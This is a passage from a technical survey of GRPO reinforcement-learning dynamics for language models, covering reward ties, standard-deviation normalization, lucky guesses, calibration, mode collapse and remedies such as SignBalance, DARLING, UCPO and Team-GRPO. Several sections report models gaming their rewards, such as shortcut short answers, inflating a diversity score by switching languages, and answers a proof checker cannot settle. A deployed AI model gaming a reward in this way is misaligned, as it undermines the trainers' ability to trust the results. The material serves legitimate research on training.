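With equal weights, removing the division barely helped, as the proof predicts. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training still failed in three of the four cases. In the brevity runs, most failed models ended up writing only a guess of about nine tokens. When the side reward favored negative answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving them nearly 100% of the time at every side-reward weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and smaller weights only delayed this.

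Cancellation in all-wrong groups is a good explanation for the failures with a small weight, but not the only one. When a careful attempt succeeds less than about 11% of the time, the shortcut earns more reward on average even with the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting. A run with those weights and no division would help separate the two causes, but the main comparison does not include one.

Normalizing the rewards separately before adding them also failed, with pass@4 between 0.02 and 0.22 on the same four tests. This method gives the side reward full-sized advantages in every group where the side reward varies, including groups where the main reward also varies.

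The remedy in the last row gives the side reward only to correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct one 0.5 and a correct answer with the side property 1. All-wrong groups again provide no learning signal, so they no longer reinforce the shortcut. In the brevity runs, this shortened answers by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 by three to five points. It does not prevent the amplification in all-correct groups, where the size of the bonus still cancels. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short was much worse, at 0.142 and 0.219, because a long correct answer then scored no higher than a wrong one.

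The remedy also requires the trainer to know which reward should come first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least from its starting point. This method picked correctness in every test, but they warn that a reward can move the model very little and still be the wrong goal.

### Lucky guesses

A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a correct solution, and that advantage is largest in groups where most answers are wrong. Wang, Basu and colleagues argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that this teaches models to guess.

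On a question with $k$ options, suppose the model reasons its way to the answer with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses at random. The share of its correct answers that come from reasoning is

$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)/k}$$

With four options and $p_r$ = 10%, only 31% of correct answers come from reasoning, mainly because the verifier checks the final answer and not how the model reached it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds to the problem. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets 3.87 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, it would get 1.9 times the advantage.

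A lucky guess can get a large advantage, but wrong guesses get negative ones, so GRPO does not necessarily reinforce guessing on average. For rewards with two values, Li and colleagues show that a behavior's average advantage is positive only if it succeeds more often than the model does overall. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so GRPO discourages it on average on any question that the model gets right more often than that. Individual lucky guesses still add noise, and the problem is worst where the model has no better method.

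Wang and colleagues also classify 56% of the problems in the MATH training set as having a limited set of possible answers, but random guesses are still rarely right. A random integer from −10 to 10 has a 4.8% chance of being right on the easiest large category, and their success rates for guessing average about 1.5% over the whole set. They also report that guessing among the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. That must be the share of problems that those ten answers cover together, because the most common one is right only 2.7% of the time, and a random choice among the ten would score about 2%.

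Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage $c$, however rare it is, and sets the wrong answers' advantages so that the group sums to zero:

$$A_+ = c, \qquad A_- = -c\,\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The size of the advantage is independent of the group's mix only for correct answers, although the paper describes it as independent for all answers. For example, a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones gets an advantage of −15$c$.

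By the group-standard-deviation identity, SignBalance also changes the multiplier on the whole update to $c$ times the share of correct answers. A group with one success in 16 then gets 12.5% of the multiplier of an evenly split group, compared with 48% under GRPO. SignBalance therefore shifts training from hard prompts to easy ones, whether or not the model is guessing on the hard ones.

| Test | GRPO | SignBalance |
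|---|---|---|
| Eight math benchmarks, 0.5B model | 34.24 | 36.61 |
| SAT-Math (multiple choice), 0.5B | 65.62 | 71.88 |
| AQuA (multiple choice), 0.5B | 29.53 | 35.43 |
| MATH-500 (open answers), 0.5B | 56.60 | 53.60 |
| Eight math benchmarks, 3B model | 42.80 | 43.78 |

The gains on multiple-choice tests fit the guessing explanation, but the evidence is thin. The SAT-Math scores correspond to 42 and 46 correct answers out of 64, a difference of four questions. *DAPO*'s method averaged 36.27 on the first set of benchmarks, almost as high as SignBalance. GRPO without the division averaged 34.23, the same as ordinary GRPO, so the division probably explains little of the gap. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved on GSM8K, where answers are free-form numbers and guessing should matter little.

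SignBalance also averaged 37.80 on six question-answering tests with a 7-billion-parameter search agent, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1, the system it builds on. A search agent can reach the right answer after useless searches. As with guessing, this leads to a tie because the verifier checks only the answer, so an inefficient path gets the same reward as an efficient one.

### Overconfident forecasts

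When a model forecasts random events, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause harm even if no rewards are tied and the reward is sound. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability, so it does not favor exaggeration.

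GRPO scores every forecast in a group against the same outcome, which introduces the bias. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the forecasts are 80% and half are 99%. When the event happens, the 99% forecasts score better by 0.21. When it doesn't, they score worse by 3.00. Over many groups, the 80% forecasts score much better on average because the rare 3.00 penalty outweighs the frequent 0.21 gains.

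Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal. The better half of the group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, whichever outcome occurs. The 99% forecasts now get +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, so their average advantage is +0.6 and the model learns to exaggerate.

In a simulation with 20 types of event, GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec then used data from CRISPR experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

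| Method | Calibration gap, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.2 points | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 3.6 points | 68% |
| RLOO | 4.0 points | 68% |
| PPO | 3.8 points | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differed, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so a trainer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The gene comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because it used a GRPO model from late in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall, but used the best checkpoints of the other three models. The simulation does not have this weakness, and changing its clipping made almost no difference.

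## What ties among correct answers do to diversity

With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers to a problem tie, however different their methods. Two equally accurate models score the same even if one always uses a single method and the other uses several, so the reward favors neither. Training can still concentrate on one method, because the trainer samples more likely answers more often and reinforces them each time.

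### Two correct answers and one wrong one

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt: correct answers $a$ and $b$, and a wrong answer $w$. A softmax policy has an adjustable score for each answer, its logit $z$, and makes the answer's probability proportional to $e^z$. The solve rate is $p = p_a + p_b$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_a} = p_a p_w, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_b} = p_b p_w$$

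If training follows this gradient in small steps, the gap between the two logits changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(z_a - z_b) = p_w\,(p_a - p_b)$$

Suppose the correct answers $a$ and $b$ have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has 50%. The logit of $a$ then rises at a rate of 0.15 and that of $b$ at 0.10. The gap between these logits is the logarithm of $p_a/p_b$, so $a$ becomes even more likely relative to $b$. GRPO's expected update multiplies both rates by the same difficulty weight, which changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

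Under the equations, $e^{-z_b} - e^{-z_a}$ also stays constant, which determines the whole path. The last column shows what $b$ would have if training preserved the original ratio.

| Solve rate | $a$ | $b$ | Ratio of $a$ to $b$ | $b$ with the ratio preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 70% | 25% | 2.7 | 38% |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 | 40% |

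Answer $b$ first gains probability from the wrong answer and then loses it to $a$. In the limit $a$ has all the probability, but the approach keeps slowing because the rate contains the factor $p_w$, which is shrinking. At a solve rate of 99%, most groups of eight also contribute no gradient because all eight answers are correct.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and conclude that collapse is inevitable. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make the stronger claim that the divergence accelerates. Their proof assumes that the advantage of a correct answer stays fixed, but that advantage shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so a real run may stop well short of collapse.

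Chance also concentrates probability on one correct answer. If $a$ and $b$ start out equally likely, the expected gap between them stays at zero, but a group of eight with four correct answers contains two of each only 37.5% of the time. After a three-to-one split, the more frequent answer's logit rises three times as much as the other's, and later updates then favor that answer in expectation. In a simulation with three equally likely correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

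They compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned along with more balls of the same color. The analogy explains why the answer that comes to dominate is arbitrary, but not why it displaces all the others, because a standard Pólya urn settles on a random mixture of colors. They also call the loss of a rare answer irreversible, but recovery is slow rather than impossible, since an answer with a probability of 1% still appears in 8% of groups of eight.

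A different update avoids the drift. *LAD* (2026) trains toward a target proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{A(y)/\eta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy, $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ sets the step size. Equally rewarded answers have equal advantages, so the target multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their ratio. Such an update also raises the expected reward, so maximizing expected reward does not by itself force the ratio to widen. The widening comes from following the gradient in the logits, where each answer's step is proportional to its probability.

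In a real language model, solutions share parameters instead of each having its own logit, and one method can be worded in many ways. The three-answer model therefore gives the direction of the pressure but not its size.

### What KL regularization does to tied answers

A KL penalty toward a reference model changes where training should end. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known optimum of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty. At that optimum, the ratio between two answers is

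$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward. If the rewards tie, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio is the reference model's, whatever the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives $a$ a probability of 10% and $b$ 0.1%. With a weak penalty, the optimum is about 99% and 1%.

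The paper calls this collapse because nearly all the probability goes to one answer. But $b$ is ten times as likely as before, and the proportions among correct answers match the reference model's. If training makes those proportions more uneven, the cause must be either the path training takes, such as drift in the logits, or a changing reference. Periodic updates to the reference, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, can lock in any earlier drift.

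A near-tie, unlike an exact tie, changes the ratio. A reward gap of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.28 if $\beta$ is 0.04, but by about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.001. These figures use the raw rewards, before dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Papers disagree about whether the penalty helps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a group. *SAGE* (2026) objects that rare correct answers gain only in proportion to their starting probability, which follows from the same formula. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse. But for tied answers, the regularized optimum does restore the reference ratio, though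 a small $\beta$ makes this effect weak.

Another proposal is to reverse the direction of the penalty. GRPO's penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which mainly discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A forward KL divergence penalizes the policy for neglecting answers that the reference model would give. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the usual focus on reverse KL has overlooked divergences that could preserve diversity. But forward KL still leaves the probability ratio between exactly tied answers the same as in the reference model, because its optimum is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(c - R(y))$ for some constant $c$. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output too varied.

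GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, using a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation in the 2026 version of their paper. It raises the reward of good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, by just enough that the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. In the example above, the required bonus for $b$ is $\beta\log 100$, or 0.0046 with $\beta$ = 0.001. In an all-correct group, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would turn that bonus into a full-sized advantage and upset the balance the method relies on.

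### Pass@k, entropy and distinct solutions

A drop in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, is the usual evidence that training narrows a model. On a single problem, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the solve rate, so shifting probability from correct answer $b$ to correct answer $a$ cannot lower it. The drop has to come from other problems, where the method behind $b$ would have worked and the method behind $a$ does not. Pass@k therefore measures diversity among correct answers only indirectly.

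Two papers compare models before and after ordinary GRPO. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measures up to pass@256. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-4B-Base and measures up to pass@128. In the table, "many attempts" means 256 attempts for the first model and 128 for the second.

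| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Many attempts, before | Many attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 63.4% | 76.5% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC23 | 40.6% | 60.2% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.1% | 10.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 8.2% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, HMMT 2025 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
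| Qwen3-4B-Base, OlympiadBench | 31.1% | 42.3% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Brumo 2025 | 16.7% | 24.7% | 55.1% | 63.2% |

Pass@1 rose on every test. With many attempts, two scores rose, one stayed the same and four fell, three of them by 1.3 points or less. The largest fall, on AMC23, was three problems out of 40. These results are consistent with some narrowing, but not with a general rule that GRPO reduces what a model can solve.

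At high $k$, pass@k also counts lucky guesses. An answer that a model reaches by chance 1% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that training with verifiable rewards promotes correct reasoning and reduces such guesses, so a lower pass@k need not mean that the model reasons less well. Verified pass@k is stricter because it counts an answer only if its reasoning is sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Math* (2025) raised verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 62.6% by rewarding the solution process. Miracle steps are jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation. Solutions that contain them tie with sound solutions under a final-answer check, but the process reward separates the two.

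Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are, gives clearer evidence of concentration. In experiments by Yu, Chen and colleagues, entropy fell throughout GRPO training, and fell fastest when they multiplied the advantages of correct answers by ten. The model trained that way also scored poorly on MATH and AIME when allowed many attempts. But entropy also includes variation in wrong answers and in wording, so a fall does not prove that the model has lost a correct method.

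The largest losses of distinct answers occur in open-ended writing. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten responses differ in meaning, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO reduced the average from 5.28 to 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 2.95 to 2.31 for a 70-billion-parameter model. A learned reward model scored the responses during training, so exact ties were probably rare. The models may have converged on the kinds of responses that the reward model scored highest, rather than drifting among equally rewarded answers.

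### Rewarding correct answers that differ

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING) as a remedy. A trained classifier identifies which answers in a group are equivalent, and each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. DARLING scales this share to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the quality reward.

Suppose all eight answers are correct, and seven use the same method while one uses another. If the trainer uses the raw shares, the seven score 1/7 each and the other scores 1. The group gave no training signal under the binary reward, but it now moves the model toward the rarer method. All-wrong groups still give no signal, because zero times any diversity score is zero. Adding a diversity reward instead of multiplying by a diversity score would also break ties within all-correct groups, as *Diversity-Enhanced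 Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows, but it would break ties within all-wrong groups too and reinforce unusual mistakes.

Multiplication can weaken the push toward correctness when the correct answers are alike. If a group has seven equivalent correct answers and one wrong one, each correct answer scores 1/7 and the wrong one scores 0. Without division by the standard deviation, the push toward correctness is then a seventh of its usual size.

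| Measure | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers out of ten, Llama 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Distinct answers out of ten, Llama 70B | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Average pass@1 on four math tests, Qwen3-4B | 14.3% | 23.4% | 26.9% |
| Average pass@128 on the same tests | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |

On mathematics, DARLING improved both accuracy and breadth. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 at pass@128. DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation, which produced part of the gain in distinct answers.

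The classifier matters as much as the formula. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the mathematics model raised its diversity score by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below plain GRPO's.

### Bonuses for rare correct answers

Another way to separate tied answers is to give more credit to those the model rarely produces. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, keeps the total advantage of the correct answers in a group unchanged but gives more of it to the less likely ones. On three models, its average pass@64 across five math benchmarks was 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points higher than GRPO's. Pass@1 fell by two points on the smallest model and barely changed on the others. The best competing method came within one point of UCPO's pass@64 on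 each model.

Another measure of diversity is the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appear in none of the other correct solutions to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. A general entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154, which suggests that making the output more random does not reliably produce different solutions. There is no figure for the models before training, so these results don't show whether GRPO itself reduced this kind of diversity.

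UCPO's formula only redistributes existing advantages, so it does nothing in an all-correct group, where they are all zero. It also weights answers by the inverse of the whole solution's probability, which is usually much lower for a long solution. The extra credit could go to length or odd phrasing instead of a different method.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In a group with three copies of $a$, one of $b$ and four wrong answers, each $a$ scores 8/3, $b$ scores 8 and the wrong answers score 0. The mean is 2, so before any division by the standard deviation, each $a$ has an advantage of 0.67 and $b$ has 6. Even when every answer in a group is correct, the method lowers the probability of the common answer.

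On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers, the method raised the share of valid answers that the trained model found from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% on a task about genetic interactions. All runs included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, so the penalty alone had not given the GRPO model broad coverage. The 44% on causal inference is the best result from 15 combinations of settings. With groups of four, the model found only 18%, probably because four answers give a very rough estimate of how common each outcome is.

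HypoSpace makes it easy to tell whether two outcomes are the same. But on a math problem with one numerical answer, every correct solution has the same outcome, so the trainer would need a classifier like DARLING's to tell methods apart. A rarity bonus also depends on a sound verifier, because if a rare answer passes through a lucky guess or a bug in the checker, the bonus reinforces it more strongly than a common correct answer.

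### Weighting correct and wrong answers differently

Yu, Chen and colleagues leave the ties among correct answers in place and reduce the weight of all correct answers relative to wrong ones. When they cut the advantages of correct answers to a tenth, the model outperformed GRPO at pass@k on all three math tests, and the difference grew with $k$. The model's entropy dipped briefly at first, then rose. But late in training, the number of problems it never solved could suddenly increase.

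They attribute the wider exploration to the sum of the advantages. In standard GRPO the sum is zero, so the logit of an answer missing from the group does not change. If correct answers count for less, the sum is negative, and every missing answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. This helps missing correct answers, but it also helps missing wrong answers that already have a high probability, which could account for the instability.

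For a single prompt, weighting correct and wrong answers differently changes the size of the expected update but not its direction, because the average gradients of both sets lie along the same line, $\nabla p$ (see the arcsine derivation). With correct answers at a tenth of their weight, the expected update falls to 19% of its usual size at a solve rate of 10%, 55% at 50% and 91% at 90%. The path in the three-answer example is therefore the same, and $a$ still pulls ahead of $b$.

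The random drift, however, falls to a tenth, because chance imbalances between $a$ and $b$ enter the update through the advantages of correct answers. At a solve rate of 50%, expected progress falls by much less. Reduced drift is only one possible explanation for the better pass@k, because the weighting also shifts training toward easier prompts, and repeated updates on one batch could add further effects.

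The full method, A-GRAE, reduces the weight of correct answers early in training and restores it as the average reward rises. It also moves the emphasis from easy prompts to hard ones. The table compares it with W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that gives correct answers less weight.

| Pass@256, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before training | GRPO | W-REINFORCE | A-GRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 96.3% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
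| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

A-GRAE scored 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than W-REINFORCE at pass@1, but the two were almost identical at pass@256. W-REINFORCE, the simpler change, may be enough for a trainer who mainly wants breadth.

### When a diversity bonus depends on the group

GRPO's baseline can cancel a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In a group of two, both answers earn the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it entirely. In a larger group, an unusual answer raises its own bonus and the bonuses of the answers it differs from. Both increases reflect a more diverse group, but raising the other answers' bonuses also raises the mean, which reduces the unusual answer's advantage.

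*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates how much of the bonus survives. For a bonus based on symmetric differences between pairs, an answer's total effect on the others equals its effect on itself. The correct gradient counts both, for a weight of 2, while GRPO gives the bonus a weight of $1-1/(G-1)$. The share that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

or 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

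For a simple bonus of this kind, the trainer can compensate by multiplying the coefficient by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No coefficient works in groups of two. Changing the coefficient also can't fully correct a reward that multiplies quality by diversity, as DARLING's does, because the difference between two answers then adds more to the better answer's reward.

The paper's correction, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the whole group:

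$$A_i = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{i\})$$

Here $R(\mathcal{G})$ is the group's total reward and $R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{i\})$ is the total recalculated without answer $i$. Groups of two need a different baseline, because removing one answer leaves no other answer for the remaining one to differ from.

The tests of both methods used a model with 9 billion parameters and two tasks. In the first, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and the error was the squared distance between its answers and the real distribution. The second was NoveltyBench, with a reward that multiplied quality by a diversity term. Neither method divided by the standard deviation.

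| Training | Survey error | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 0.491 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 0.081 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 0.179 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 0.077 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With two answers per question, GRPO converged on the majority opinion and ended up further from the real distribution than the untrained model was. Adding the division left the error at 0.508. On NoveltyBench, GRPO produced better single answers but fewer distinct ones. In groups of two, a larger diversity coefficient made its answers more alike.

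The distortion matters more for some rewards than for others. In exact calculations for small sets of answers, with quality times distance as the reward, GRPO reached 83% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of two, 90% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight. DARLING used groups of eight, which may be why it still increased diversity. When the reward was correctness times the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO reached only 67%, 53% and 44% respectively, because it converged on a single correct strategy. When identical answers split a fixed reward, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, GRPO reached 61% in groups of two but 100% in groups of four and eight.

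Team-GRPO's estimates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of a leave-one-out baseline in groups of four or more. It needs no extra model calls if the bonus comes from pairwise comparisons, but a judge that scores the whole set has to make one extra call per answer.

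## Making the reward finer

The most direct way to reduce ties is to score answers on a finer scale, for example by giving partial credit. This helps only if the new distinctions reflect real differences in quality and separate answers to the same prompt. A reward that gives every answer to one problem 0.6 and every answer to another 0.8 is finer than a binary reward, but it still leaves every advantage in both groups at zero. If a finer score breaks a complete tie with noise alone, normalization turns that noise into a full-sized update, which is worse than leaving the tie in place.

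### Binary and graded scores on one task

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) compares binary and graded rewards on unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing certain knowledge. The experiments used a 3.8-billion-parameter model and 20 targets, such as the author Stephen King, each with a list of forbidden names and phrases. The binary reward is 1 if an answer contains none of these and 0 otherwise. The first graded reward is $e^{-m/\tau}$, where $m$ is the number of forbidden mentions and $\tau$ sets how fast the reward falls. The second subtracts a weight for each forbidden item that appears, with larger weights for items more closely related to the target. The paper tests three ways of distributing these weights.

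The table averages their three forgetting tests, which measure how much of the reference answer the model still gives. Lower is better.

| Reward | Remaining knowledge |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.608 |
| Binary | 0.382 |
| Count of mentions | 0.393 |
| Importance weights, raw | 0.381 |
| Importance weights, linear | 0.384 |
| Importance weights, smoothed | 0.362 |

Only the smoothed weights ended clearly ahead of the binary reward, and their lead was small compared with the variation between targets. The gain in speed was larger, with training on smoothed weights reaching the binary reward's final level after 500 steps instead of 1,500.

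The count-based reward ended slightly behind the binary reward even though it takes many more values. It gives a minor associated name the same weight as the target's own name and counts repetitions, so some of its distinctions have little to do with how much the model reveals. The exponential curve also gives most counts nearly the same reward. With $\tau$ = 0.5, the best setting tested, answers with one, two, three and four mentions score 0.135, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.0003. If these four answers form a group, their advantages are 1.72, −0.37, −0.65 and −0.69, almost as if the first answer were right and the others equally wrong.

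### Distance scores and partial credit

The kind of action being scored can limit how fine a reward is in practice. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate a phone from screenshots. It scored a tap by its distance from the target, which spread the rewards widely. An action from a fixed menu, such as pressing the back button or ending the task, earned 1 for an exact match, partial credit for the right type of action with the wrong details, and 0 otherwise. Despite the partial credit, the scores for these actions clustered near 0 and 1.

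The agent also became more consistent during training and often chose the same action in every sample. More levels of partial credit cannot separate identical actions. Under standard GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%.

Distance scores can also draw distinctions that don't matter. Two taps inside the same button have the same effect, but a score based on the distance from its center ranks one above the other. If all eight taps in a group hit the button, GRPO will train the agent to hit the middle as strongly as it would train it to hit the button. Giving every tap inside the button the same score avoids this.

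### What a rubric's point total hides

A rubric's reward is less fine-grained than its number of criteria suggests, because most criteria do not separate the answers in a group. Across four datasets and three models, Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. At those rates, only about two to five criteria in a ten-criterion rubric distinguish between answers.

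Adding up points creates further ties, since two answers can meet different criteria and reach the same total. Yazdani and colleagues replace the total with an estimate from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

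$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all of the answer's verdicts. An answer that meets a very hard criterion and misses an average one can then score higher than an answer that does the reverse, even though both meet one criterion.

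In groups of eight, this method reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. No such formula can break ties between answers that have identical verdicts on every criterion.

The new distinctions seem to be more than judging noise. When the judge rescored the same answers, more pairs stayed separated and in the same order under the estimated qualities than under the point totals. The effect on training was less consistent. Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria the trained model met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with point totals for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.1 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.2 points lower for Qwen3.5-2B. Each result comes from a single training run.

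### Training the rubric along with the model

A fixed rubric separates fewer answers as the model learns to meet its criteria. One response is to train a rubric writer alongside the model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach with one Qwen3-8B model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and writing rubrics. On 100 test prompts, the silent share was 32% at step 200 and between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, but it rose to 44% at step 1,000. The rise shows that new rubrics don't necessarily separate more answers, though chance may explain part of it because it comes from one checkpoint and a small set of prompts.

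RACE switches to rubric training when too many groups have uniformly high scores. It also checks whether the answers in a tied or nearly tied group differ in wording and meaning. If they do, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair. RACE then rewards the rubric writer for separating the pair in the same order.

When all the answers in a group tie, this procedure uses a fixed tie-breaking rule to choose the pair, so the rubric writer learns to reproduce an arbitrary order. Despite this, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether a scoring method prefers the better answer, compared with 46.0 for the fixed schedule. The trained model averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. About 24.5% of groups still gave no training signal, mostly because every answer scored high.

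### When a proof checker reaches no verdict

A logic-based verifier may prove an answer, refute it, or run out of attempts without settling the question. Scoring these outcomes 1, 0 and 0.5 treats an inconclusive result as if the answer were half right. But the result may be inconclusive because the translation into the checker's formal language failed or the proof was too hard to find.

The middle score can also do harm in a group with no proved answers. Suppose three of eight answers are inconclusive and five are refuted. The inconclusive ones get an advantage of 1.291, the same as three correct answers would get in a group with five wrong ones. The model can then learn to write answers that the checker cannot settle.

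Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used a proof checker to train models on 7,500 math problems without reference answers. For each group of eight rollouts, JURY-RL takes the most common answer and translates it and the problem into Lean. A second model checks the translation, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If one succeeds, every rollout with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. JURY-RL uses the same fallback reward whether the answer is refuted or the result is inconclusive.

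The researchers compared several fallbacks. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the group that gave the majority answer. If the fallback rewards the majority anyway, the advantages follow the formulas for right-or-wrong rewards, with $\alpha$ in place of the share of correct answers, so the update reinforces an answer that has just failed the check. If the fallback gives every rollout zero, the group is silent. Their proposed rule, ResZero, gives

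$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for majority answers}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the others}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with rollout $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, and $c$ is a penalty on the majority, set to 0.01. The rewards always sum to zero. The table shows the resulting advantages in groups of eight.

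| Split of the answers | Majority-vote fallback | ResZero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 agree | 0 | 0 |
| 7 agree, 1 differs | 0.38, −2.65 | −0.38, 2.65 |
| 6 agree, 2 differ | 0.58, −1.73 | −0.58, 1.73 |
| 4 agree, 3 share a second answer, 1 gives a third | 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | −0.02, 0.84, −2.42 |

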